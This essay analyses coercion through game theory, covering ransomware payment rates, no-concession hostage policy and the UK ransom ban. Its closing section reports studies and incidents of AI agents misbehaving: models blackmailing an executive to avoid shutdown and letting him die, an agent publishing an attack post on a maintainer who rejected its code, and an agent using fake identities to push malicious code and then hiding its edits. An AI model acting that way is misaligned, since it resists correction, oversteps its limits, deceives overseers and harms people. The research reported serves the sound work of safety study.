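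It is hard to say how much of this decline came from the broken promises. Police also seized servers, exposed affiliates and identified the leader, and sanctions against him made paying LockBit effectively illegal for American and British organisations. Counts of listed victims do not show how many still paid. Researchers cited by Help Net Security think affiliates who had moved to rival brands may not have wanted to return, which suggests LockBit's reputation among criminals mattered at least as much as its reputation among victims. Affiliates had reason to stay away, since up to 114 of the original 194 had paid thousands to join and apparently never received a ransom.

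The police acknowledged in October 2024 that many affiliates had probably moved to other schemes and that total ransomware revenue had risen that year. Victims have since become less willing to pay, and an estimated 28 percent paid in 2025, but an affiliate who left LockBit could make his next demand under a name the police had not discredited.

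## Why targets give in one by one, and how they refuse together

A ransomware victim that pays may save its own files, but its money also helps finance attacks on others. If no victim ever paid, extortionists would have little reason to attack anyone. Similarly, people often argue that the cities facing the Mongols were in a prisoner's dilemma, because each did best to surrender although together they might have stopped the invasion.

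Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, which hoped to apply game theory to nuclear strategy. In this one, the police hold two suspects separately. Both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. But confessing "benefits the actor, no matter what the other does", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats this as the defining feature of the dilemma. The comparison with the cities therefore holds only if each city did better by surrendering, whatever the others did.

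### Ten targets and two punishments

The conqueror in the chain-store game always has enough soldiers to punish every refusal. Suppose instead that a coercer threatens ten targets at once but can punish only two. It demands something worth 40 from each and threatens harm of 100. For simplicity, assume everyone believes that it will spare those who yield and punish as many refusers as it can, choosing at random if there are more than two.

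| Number of targets that refuse | Chance that the coercer punishes a given refuser | Average loss from refusing | Loss from yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 100 | 40 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 50 | 40 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 33 | 40 |
| 10 | 1/5 | 20 | 40 |

A target loses 100 if it refuses alone and 40 if it yields, so on its own it yields. If all ten targets refuse, each loses 20 on average. A target loses less by refusing than by yielding only when more than five targets refuse.

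Universal submission and universal refusal are therefore both stable, because no target gains by doing the opposite of what it expects all the others to do. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Each target would keep an agreement to hold out as long as it trusted the others to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone would have to enforce the agreement, because each side would gain by breaking it.

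A limit on how many targets the coercer can punish cannot by itself create a prisoner's dilemma. If the coercer can punish c of the ten targets and all of them refuse, each loses 10 × c on average. Yielding is the better choice whatever the others do only if that average is more than the 40 a target loses by yielding, and then the targets are also better off all yielding than all refusing.

The Mongols could not besiege every town at once, so if many towns had held out as long as Otrar did, each might have had better odds. But the Mongols used conscripts, so they could punish more towns as they advanced. To refuse together, towns would have had to start early, though they had little reason to count on one another.

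### The coercer's answer: a list

The coercer can break up a common refusal without any more soldiers. It numbers the targets from one to ten and announces that it will punish the two refusers with the lowest numbers. Targets 1 and 2 now know that refusing means certain punishment, whatever anyone else does, so they yield. Targets 3 and 4 can work out that they would then be the lowest-numbered refusers, so they yield as well. The same reasoning applies to each following pair until all ten have given in. The coercer collects 400 and punishes nobody. If it could punish only one target, the result would be the same, except that the targets would give in one at a time instead of in pairs.

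If ten targets refuse and there is no list, each faces a one-in-five chance of harm, a risk they can tolerate. The list puts all the danger on two of them, who have no reason to bear it for the sake of the other eight.

For the argument to work, target 10 has to trust that nine others will all reason correctly. The volunteers in Tingley and Walter's experiment did not reason as the argument assumes. But if the coercer approaches the targets in order, nobody needs to think ten steps ahead, because each target can see that the ones before it have yielded. An army on the march doesn't even need to announce the order, since the next town on the road knows that it is next.

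The list is also risky for a coercer with no track record. By the rule v < (p − q) × H, targets 1 and 2 yield only if the chance of harm after refusing (p) exceeds the chance of harm after complying (q) by more than 0.4. If they think the coercer is bluffing and refuse, it has to use both its punishments on them, and the other eight can then refuse safely.

### The targets' answer: a fund

The targets can respond by insuring one another. Before the coercer acts, each pays 20 into a common fund, for a total of 200, enough to compensate two victims in full. Target 1 still expects punishment if it refuses, but the fund will cover the loss, so refusing costs it nothing beyond the 20 it has already paid. Yielding would cost it another 40. The same holds for every other target, however many refuse, so the order on the list no longer matters. If the coercer sees this and gives up, the targets can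 take their money back.

The targets have to pay into the fund before the coercer strikes, because afterward the eight unharmed targets would each have to give up 20 to cover someone else's loss, and they might prefer not to. A target that stays out of the fund to save money risks being moved to the top of the coercer's list.

Such a fund works only for losses that money can repair, such as a destroyed wall or a company's ruined computers. It can't bring back a dead hostage or make stolen medical records private again.

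### When refusing together fails

The fund costs each target 10 for every punishment the coercer can carry out. If the coercer can carry out four, the fund costs as much as yielding, and if it can carry out more, the targets do better to yield. So in this example, the coercer only needs to be able to punish half the targets at once, not all of them, to remove the advantage of refusing together.

Extortionists who lock files are far beyond that limit. They have already done the damage when they make their demand, and they punish refusal by doing nothing. A group that has locked a thousand companies' files can withhold a thousand keys as easily as one. Ransomware victims therefore don't protect one another by refusing at the same time. Their refusals can help others only by making the next attack less profitable.

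Rewards for the first to yield can turn the game into a real prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the coercer promises to give back 25 to any target that yields while at least four others are refusing. If the other nine all refuse, a target loses 15 by yielding and 20 by refusing. Yielding also means a smaller loss for any other number of refusers, so all ten targets yield. Nobody then qualifies for the reward, so the coercer gives nothing back and each target loses the full 40.

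A fund that the targets have already paid into would still work against this offer, because refusing would cost them nothing more, but it would fail against a reward larger than the demand. A target may even count its neighbours' suffering as a reward, as some of Cortés's allies did.

Targets that cannot communicate have no fund or agreement, so each has to guess what the others will do. If they choose independently, refusing is worthwhile in the original game only for a target that thinks each of the others has at least about a 50% chance of refusing. A coercer can leave fewer targets that confident by negotiating with each one privately, as ransomware groups do.

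### Making refusal certain in advance

Even when a coercer can punish every target, the targets can try to make its threats worthless in advance. Suppose each threat costs the coercer 5 to prepare and the demand is still 40. The coercer breaks even when one target in eight pays. If it is sure that nobody will pay, it has no financial reason to make threats, however much harm it could do.

A target that has received the threat would rather pay 40 than lose 100, and the coercer knows it. The target's promise to refuse is hard to believe for the same reason as the coercer's promise to punish, so the target needs a commitment device of its own. A law against paying could be one. In the compliance rule, it adds an expected fine to v. If refusing always leads to the harm and paying always prevents it, the expected fine has to be above 60 to make the target refuse. If the authorities discover only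 half of all payments, the fine itself has to be above 120, which is more than the harm the coercer threatened. The fine can be smaller if criminals have a reputation for harming targets that have paid. With a one-in-five chance of harm after payment, an expected fine above 40 is enough.

### No concessions to hostage-takers

The United States has tried for half a century to convince terrorists that it will not pay for hostages. When gunmen held diplomats in Khartoum in 1973, President Nixon said publicly that the United States would not pay blackmail. According to HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas*, the captors killed two Americans and a Belgian shortly after his statement was broadcast, and the killings made the policy permanent. Kidnappings in Latin America and embassy seizures later declined, which strengthened the belief that refusing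 concessions deterred them.

HSToday gives other reasons for the decline. Kidnappings in Latin America fell as governments destroyed the groups responsible, often with great brutality, and embassies became much harder to enter. Governments were becoming less willing to meet demands over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much their refusals contributed.

The best-known statistical evidence is in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). The paper sorts countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and counts the kidnappings associated with each group over time. Its model allows the underlying rate of kidnapping to change at certain dates, which it estimates from the data. The researchers found that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the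 group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more in 1978–2013.

These effects are large and in the direction the theory predicts, but nobody assigned concessions at random. Countries that pay may also have more aid workers and engineers living where kidnappers operate, and a group strong enough to win a ransom is probably strong enough to take more hostages. The difference between the two periods also suggests that the effect depends on who the kidnappers are and what they want. Sandler accepts that refusing to pay does not fully protect a country's citizens, since terrorists also kidnapped Americans and Britons for publicity.

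*Four Myths About Ransoms*, an essay arguing that governments should pay, counts as a myth the idea that refusing to pay deters kidnappers. One reason to doubt this idea is that kidnappers may direct their demands at a government other than the hostage's own, in which case a refusal by the hostage's government makes little difference to what they expect to gain.

The policy is also less certain than it sounds. The press-freedom campaigner Joel Simon told PopMatters that it was "something of a political slogan". He said the United States negotiates when a government such as Iran's imprisons an American, and that it negotiated with the Taliban for a captured soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, but would not for a journalist the group had taken. In his view, the policy applies only when a designated terrorist organisation takes an American, and only in some of those cases. These exceptions give kidnappers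 reason to hope that the United States will negotiate with them too.

Private payers weaken the commitment too. Clendenin argues in *No Concessions* that the American policy is "toothless" while companies go on paying ransoms with their insurers' support. Ransom insurance repays a target for giving in, whereas the common fund in the ten-target game repays it for the harm it suffers by refusing. The insurance therefore reduces v almost to nothing and makes nearly any demand acceptable. A British home secretary eventually barred UK insurers from reimbursing ransoms paid to terrorists.

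Governments that want to close such gaps end up threatening the victims' families. A senior American official reportedly told the family of James Foley, the first American the Islamic State beheaded, that the government would prosecute them if they paid a ransom.

### How many ransomware victims still pay

Most ransomware victims are free to pay, but far fewer now seem to do so. Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore* cites an estimate by Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, that about 85 percent paid in 2019. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), from Coveware's parent company Veeam, puts the rate among Coveware's cases at 28 percent in early 2024. It rose to 36 percent in the next quarter, then fell unevenly to 19 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. Where attackers had stolen data without locking files, only 15 percent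 paid. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the rate rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80 percent of incidents still ended without a payment.

Other estimates differ in both level and trend. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that 78.9 percent of victims paid in 2022, 62.8 percent in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. S-RM, a consultancy that handles cyber incidents, saw the share of victims who paid rise from 14 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 2,158 people in 17 countries between January and March 2026, found that 48 percent of victims whose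 files were encrypted paid, close to the average of the previous four years.

| Source | Which victims | Earlier rate | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veeam | Coveware's own cases | 28% (early 2024) | 19% (second quarter of 2026) |
| TechRadar | Chainalysis's estimate for all victims | 62.8% (2024) | 28% (2025) |
| DLA Piper | Victims in S-RM's data | 14% (2024) | 24% (2025) |
| Sophos | Victims with encrypted files, in a survey | about 50% (four-year average) | 48% (2026 report) |

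Chainalysis's payment rate more than halved in a year when Coveware's moved only a few points. If Chainalysis compares payments with the attacks that gangs claim, a rise in false claims would lower its rate even if victims behaved as before. Coveware sees only the organisations that ask for its help, and Veeam warns that they are not representative.

The Sophos and Coveware results are easier to reconcile because Sophos counted only victims whose files attackers had encrypted. Victims still pay fairly often for a decryption key they need, but much less often for a promise to delete stolen data, and such promises now make up more of what the gangs sell. Part of the fall in payments therefore comes from the gangs' shift to a weaker kind of threat.

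Recent cases have given victims more reasons to doubt those promises. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a June 2026 attack on Klue, a software company, by a fairly new group called Icarus. Someone reportedly paid Icarus to delete the data, but it then emerged that another criminal group had the victims' names and samples of their data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid The Gentlemen to delete its data, and that the group later listed MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too.

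The group CL0P has run something close to the ten-target game, with no limit on punishments. It has repeatedly broken into software that many organisations use and demanded money from hundreds of them at about the same time. Coveware's *Why zero-day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) reports that about a quarter of victims paid in the first campaign. In a later one, which affected several hundred organisations, Coveware recorded no payments. The victims had not agreed with each other to refuse. In one campaign many could work out for themselves what CL0P had taken, and in another the data was not very sensitive. Naming hundreds of companies at once may also have reduced the embarrassment for each.

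Fewer payments have not led to fewer attacks. Comparitech, a research firm cited by Infosecurity Magazine, counted 2,627 claimed attacks between July and September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, although victims had confirmed only 247 of them. Even allowing for false claims, gangs evidently still think the business is worth their time. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that gangs took in about $820 million in 2025, compared with $892 million in 2024, and that the 2025 figure is expected to reach $900 million as Chainalysis identifies more payments. The median payment rose 368 percent in 2025, to $59,556. Gangs that skip encryption also spend less on each attack, so they can break even at a lower payment rate.

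Organisations that refuse in public usually see the threat carried out. Stadler Rail, a Swiss train manufacturer, rejected a demand for 10 million francs in July 2026, and the group Everest published 201 gigabytes of its data. After the state of Berlin refused to pay 30 bitcoin, about $2.3 million, the group Rhysida published more than five terabytes of data. This included citizens' personal information, so much of the harm fell on people who had not made the decision to refuse.

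### A pledge between governments

In 2023 governments tried to agree not to pay ransoms. The Counter Ransomware Initiative (2023), a group that began under American leadership in 2021, announced its first joint statement against member governments paying them. It then had 50 members, made up of 48 countries, the European Union and Interpol. According to the statement's central sentence, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, "relevant institutions under our national government authority should not pay ransomware extortion demands".

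The pledge leaves out most victims. Tech Newsday's *Forty-eight governments pledge not to pay ransomware gangs* (2023) pointed out that members did not promise to stop businesses, states, provinces or towns from paying. American officials had considered banning ransom payments outright and decided against it. The gap at the local level is large, since 72 percent of the state and local government bodies in the Sophos survey paid, more than in any other sector.

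The members also promised to help one another respond if attackers hit a government or an essential service. This is the closest the initiative comes to the common fund, because it reduces what a member loses by refusing. In October 2025 the Counter Ransomware Initiative's *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (2025), a statement by its 74 members, repeated the commitment to support members facing attacks. A year later the group met again in Singapore with 76 members but published no joint statement (Pérez-Alonso, 2026, *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*). A pledge deters attackers only if they hear of it and believe it, so a meeting without a statement does little to help, though the group may have had nothing new to announce.

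### Britain's plan for a ban

Britain intends to go further than a pledge. From January to April 2025 the government consulted on a law to stop public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms, and received 223 responses. According to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*, 72 percent backed the ban, 68 percent thought it would reduce the money reaching criminals, and 60 percent thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, so they are better evidence of support for the ban than of whether it would work.

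The government confirmed the plan in July 2025, but it then seemed to stall. In mid-2026 Computer Weekly's opinion article *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* noted that the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, had not mentioned the ban. The government announced the ban again on 3 December 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, it will cover hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs, and will go into the National Security Bill. The ban is not yet law, and the government has given no timetable.

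Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites a BBC report that the ban will also apply when criminals have only stolen data, and that organisations that break it will face sanctions, including fines. The government did not explain in its official announcement how it would enforce the ban.

The Cabinet Office calls the ban the first of its kind, but IT-Administrator's *UK* reports that North Carolina and Florida have barred their public bodies from paying since 2022. Comparing attacks on public bodies there with attacks in neighbouring states would test the idea better than the British consultation does.

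Some people doubt that attackers would notice the ban. In early 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, held a workshop for 38 people, including security chiefs, insurers, lawyers and officials. Some participants said that most attackers are opportunists who do not single out British victims. They also thought the ban would barely reduce the gangs' income, because British organisations probably make up less than a tenth of victims worldwide. Gangs that do choose their victims can turn to private companies, which the ban still allows to pay.

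### The first victims and the secret payers

Even if a ban eventually deterred attacks, some victims would be harmed in the meantime. Attackers will not know at first whether British hospitals will refuse to pay, and the easiest way to find out is to attack one. In the ten-target game, the fund repays the targets that the coercer singles out. A ban without compensation leaves the first victims with the whole loss, while others benefit later. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* that the ban risks either criminalising desperate victims or leaving those who obey it with long and expensive disruption.

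Little of the money the government is spending alongside the ban looks like a fund for those victims. It announced £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses use the National Cyber Security Centre's services, but most of those businesses will still be free to pay ransoms. The Budget set aside another £154 million for general cyber defence, which might prevent some attacks, but none of it is promised to a hospital that refuses to pay and loses its records.

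An exemption for emergencies would spare some patients harm, but it would also give gangs a reason to put lives at risk, since a hospital would then be allowed to pay. Respondents to the consultation disagreed about whether to allow any exemptions.

A ban may also lead victims to hide their payments. Leaked chat logs from the Silent Ransom Group, which steals data from law firms, identified several victims that had paid to keep their cases from becoming public. Under a ban, a hospital that paid would want to hide the payment as well as the attack, and the gang could come back and threaten to reveal the payment.

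The government also plans to make medium and large companies report a ransomware attack within 72 hours of discovering it and tell the authorities if they pay, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*. This should reveal more about companies that are still allowed to pay than about organisations covered by the ban. An organisation that had broken the ban would have to report itself, and a larger fine would give it more reason to keep quiet.

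## Language models that threaten: experiments and incidents

The threats described so far came from people, but since 2025 researchers have also studied threats from language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or changing computer code. Someone threatened by an agent has to judge its means, will and assurance, as a town facing the Mongols did.

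### Blackmail in a fictional company

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a safety report on its model Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at an invented company and read emails revealing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. According to Fortune (2025), they left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* reports that it threatened to reveal the affair 84 percent of the time.

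A month later Anthropic reported a larger study, covering 16 models from several developers. In its main scenario the model plays Alex, an email assistant that learns from its inbox that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and will shut Alex down at five that afternoon. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* explains that a run had to meet two conditions to count as blackmail, one of which was passing an automatic check that the model had written to the right address and used threatening words. The same article and Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, report the results.

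| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

The models often acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail raised an ethical problem, but went ahead anyway. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, said that either of two conditions was enough to produce such behaviour: a conflict between the model's goals and the developers', or a threat to replace the model or reduce its autonomy.

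In a more extreme scenario, the models could use what Schelling calls brute force and let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert that would have saved him. Most were willing to do so when they both faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with his plans.

### Would the executive have believed it?

The researchers measured how often models sent threats in this scenario. No person had to decide whether to believe one, so the percentages don't show how often such threats would work.

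Kyle would have had some reason to take Alex seriously. Alex knew about the affair and could send emails, and a system about to be shut down has little to lose by carrying out its threat. The five o'clock shutdown also supplied the deadline that Schelling thought such demands need. But the deadline applied to Alex as well, and Kyle might have switched it off as soon as he read the message. Alex could also give him little assurance that complying would end the threat. If he cancelled the shutdown, Alex would still know about the affair and could make another demand the next day, like a ransomware group that keeps a copy of stolen data.

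The study also doesn't show what a model would do after a refusal, which is where Kreps and Wilson's weak and strong types differ. Researchers could test this by having Kyle reply that the shutdown will go ahead and recording whether the model reveals the affair. Without that step, nobody can tell whether the threats counted in the 96 percent figure were bluffs.

No reputation could form in these tests, because each run started afresh. But a real target who had read the published results would think it quite likely that an agent in Alex's position would threaten him, even if he had never dealt with one. He would know much less about whether it would carry out the threat.

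### The objection that the scene was rigged

Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real settings usually offer better alternatives, such as raising the problem with someone. Lynch, quoted in the forum discussion *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, said he tried hundreds of prompts before he got Claude to blackmail anyone. He was then surprised that the same prompts worked on every other leading model.

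*Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes another writer, nostalgebraist, calling the study's approach "deeply, offensively unserious work". Zvi thought nostalgebraist had raised very good points but was demanding more rigour than the study needed. A model trained on human writing has seen many stories in which a character discovers a secret just before he needs it, and it may continue the scene as one of those stories. If so, the blackmail rates measure how strongly the scene suggests blackmail.

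A contrived test can still be useful if it shows how much pressure a model needs before it misbehaves. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards drastic action, so that researchers could compare their own prompts with the ones businesses write. Without such a measure, the 2025 results show that models from several developers could blackmail someone without any user asking them to, but not how often an office assistant would do it.

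Whether the model believed the scene was real could also bias the results in either direction. It might blackmail more freely than it would in real life if it treated the scene as fiction, or behave better if it suspected a test. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) cites the Anthropic study as evidence that models often recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested this more directly on Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers recreated the scene with Alex, using a fixed inbox of 11 emails and giving the model up to 22 turns to read and write messages. The larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, blackmailed Kyle in 121 of 240 runs. Adding a statement that the scene was a real deployment did not clearly change the rate. But the model had rarely remarked that the scene might be a test even without the statement, so the experiment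 can't settle how the statement would affect models that do suspect a test.

### Newer models in the same scene

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the company changed its safety training after Claude 4, and that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning no blackmail. In a separate 2026 replication, *Narration-of-Thought* tested whether a way of prompting models to reason aloud would reduce blackmail and corporate espionage. The researchers could not measure any improvement because the models refused, or ran out of space in the middle of what looked like a refusal.

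Developers may have trained models not to resort to blackmail, or the models may have learned to recognise this particular scene, which had been public for a year and widely discussed. It is hard to tell which by asking the models. In *I must delete the evidence*, researchers asked several models whether they were in a test while instructing them to help with a crime. GPT-5.2 said yes in seven cases out of ten, and Claude Sonnet 4 said yes every time. But the transcripts contained signs that the models took the question itself as a clue, so the answers do not show what they would have suspected without it.

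The Qwen result shows that the behaviour had not disappeared by late 2026 and that training can easily change it. After the researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to accept facts stated in a prompt, blackmail fell to 33 runs in 240, although the training was not designed to prevent it. A target who knew only that "an AI" had threatened him could therefore infer very little from the record of AI systems in general. He would need to know the model, and even the version.

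### Simulated nuclear crises

Simulated crises, in which models play both sides, can show how a threat changes what the other side does. The blackmail tests cannot, because no target answers. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were considerably more aggressive and very sensitive to the scenario's wording, and they did not adjust much to differences between opponents. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises both studies and argues that such designs usually leave too little room for reputation to build up.

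In Payne's simulation, three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed its opponent, predicted its next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave each a hidden number between −95 and 1,000. A model could see what its opponent had announced and done over the last five turns. Serious deceptions stayed in the model's memory longer and faded gradually.

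Payne counted 285 conditional threats by language models, of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27 percent) and otherwise kept going or escalated. Sechser found a higher success rate for threats between real states, but he counted only full compliance, whereas Payne counted any reduction in violence on the next turn. Opponents that had not been threatened de-escalated after 25 percent of moves at the nuclear level, which suggests that a stated threat added little. When a model used a nuclear weapon, the opponent de-escalated in only 14 or 18 percent of cases, depending on which of Payne's counts is used.

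| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional threats made | 34 | 241 | 10 |
| Did roughly what it had announced | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Went further than announced | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Did less than announced | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| Opponents rated its announcements highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |

The second to fourth rows cover all announcements, so they do not directly measure how often a model carried out a conditional threat. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced about equally often. Claude kept its word 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but when it chose to use or threaten nuclear weapons, it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced. It made seven times as many threats as Claude and seldom acted on them in games without a deadline. Claude described it as having "bluffed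 on nuclear posturing twice".

### What the models learned from each other's past

The models cited one another's past behaviour in their written reasoning, and their ratings reflected it. Gemini, which played erratically, received the lowest scores. Payne found that the few threats that worked came from players that had already shown they would act, much as in the chain-store game.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 built up a reputation for restraint and lost all four of its games against the other models. Opponents treated its statements as credible, but those statements were mild. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, Gemini predicted that it was bluffing again and lost when GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes. A simulation rule that turned some moves into accidents then escalated the strikes to all-out nuclear war.

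Game theory offers one explanation for such reversals. A player near the end of a game, like Kreps and Wilson's weak conqueror at the last city, has little reason to protect its reputation, so a target should trust its record least then. GPT-5.2's opponents mistakenly treated its record as equally informative on every turn. Payne's explanation is that training had made the model reluctant to escalate, but certain defeat could overcome that reluctance. The two explanations could both be true, and his design cannot separate them because the games with deadlines also had different and more frightening scenarios.

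Believing a threat did not make the models give way. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side found the other highly credible, yet they escalated to nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended by the seventh. Across all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. Payne calls this remarkable and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may discourage capitulation, or that the models treated any concession as a disaster for their reputation.

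The instructions may explain more of it than he allows. In one scenario the models were told that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another that losing would end their country's independence. Territory decided who won, and a model gained nothing by sparing a rival that had yielded, so conceding brought no safety. In the compliance rule, v was close to everything the player had, and there was hardly any assurance to make q small. Threats to destroy cities also won little territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules favoured action over threats.

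Neither side had a record at the start of a game, so Payne supplied a prior through briefings that described one leader as cautious and the other as erratic and fond of risk. He gave the models memory of only the current game, so a reputation earned against one opponent did not carry over to the next. He warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

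### A rejected code change

In February 2026 an AI agent apparently punished Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer, for rejecting its code change. An account called crabby-rathbun had submitted a small improvement to Matplotlib, the widely used free charting software he helps maintain. He rejected it because the project had reserved that task for human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

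The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had published about him. The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code only because an AI had written it. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent had researched his background first. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows such tools closely, thought the account was running on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents, and was autonomous enough to have responded by itself.

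It is less certain how much a human directed the agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls it an "alleged" AI agent and points out that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI systems. Some of the press coverage was also unreliable. Ars Technica had to withdraw its article on the incident because it contained quotations that an AI had made up.

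If the account is right, the agent punished Shambaugh without first warning him that it would attack him if he refused, so he had no threat to believe or disbelieve when he closed the request. The post could still lead other maintainers to expect the same treatment if they turn an agent away. It was a weak demonstration, though, because publishing a blog post takes an agent almost no effort, so the post showed little about what the agent would do if it had to sacrifice something significant. The post also contained no promise to leave cooperative maintainers alone. Shambaugh responded by describing the whole episode on his own blog, which gave the agent's conduct more publicity than the agent could have wanted if it hoped to have its code accepted.

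Any reputation the post created belongs to an account name that its operator can abandon. Maintainers are more likely to remember that an AI agent did this than to remember which one. Like ransomware victims who cannot tell one group from another, they would then be more suspicious of all agents, including those that behave well.

### False identities in a British test

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported a more serious case from a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent did something outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

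In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but he refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

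AISI describes deception and pressure, but no threat to harm the maintainer if he refused, so the agent did not coerce him by the definitions used here. It tried to make him think that approval was safe and that other people wanted it. Unlike the pirates' black flag, which was meant to show a crew what it was facing, the invented identities were meant to keep the maintainer from knowing.

The attempt failed because the maintainer could look at the code and did not have to guess at the agent's intentions. Another member of the public, who suspected the code was malicious, opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose. Such inspection protects against a false assurance, but it would not have helped against a real threat, because the recipient can't examine the harm in advance. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

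According to the technical report quoted by Willison, it is "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off filters that ordinary users cannot remove. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by legitimate means. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed, so the faulty instructions are only part of the explanation.

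The Record reports that AISI reviewed more than 212,000 messages from the runs. It compares the case with two others disclosed in the previous three weeks, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems during tests. According to AISI, neither of those cases involved deceiving people. Outside confirmation is still limited. AISI planned an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models, but declined an interview with Scientific American.

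Mythos 5 came out after the training changes that Anthropic credits with ending blackmail in its own tests. Even if those changes worked, they did not stop Mythos 5 from pressuring a stranger in another way. The blackmail test gave the tested model a secret it could reveal and a reason to protect itself, whereas AISI's agent had no secret to reveal and, as far as AISI can tell, was only trying to finish its task.

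Unlike the models in Payne's games, these agents could use what earlier runs had left behind. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts and files it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Agents could pass on a reputation in the same way. If an account gained the trust of a project's maintainers, the next agent to use it would start with a track record it had not earned. GitHub, which hosted the project, has worked with AISI to remove what the agents left behind and to notify the users they contacted.

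## Could an AI with no record coerce governments?

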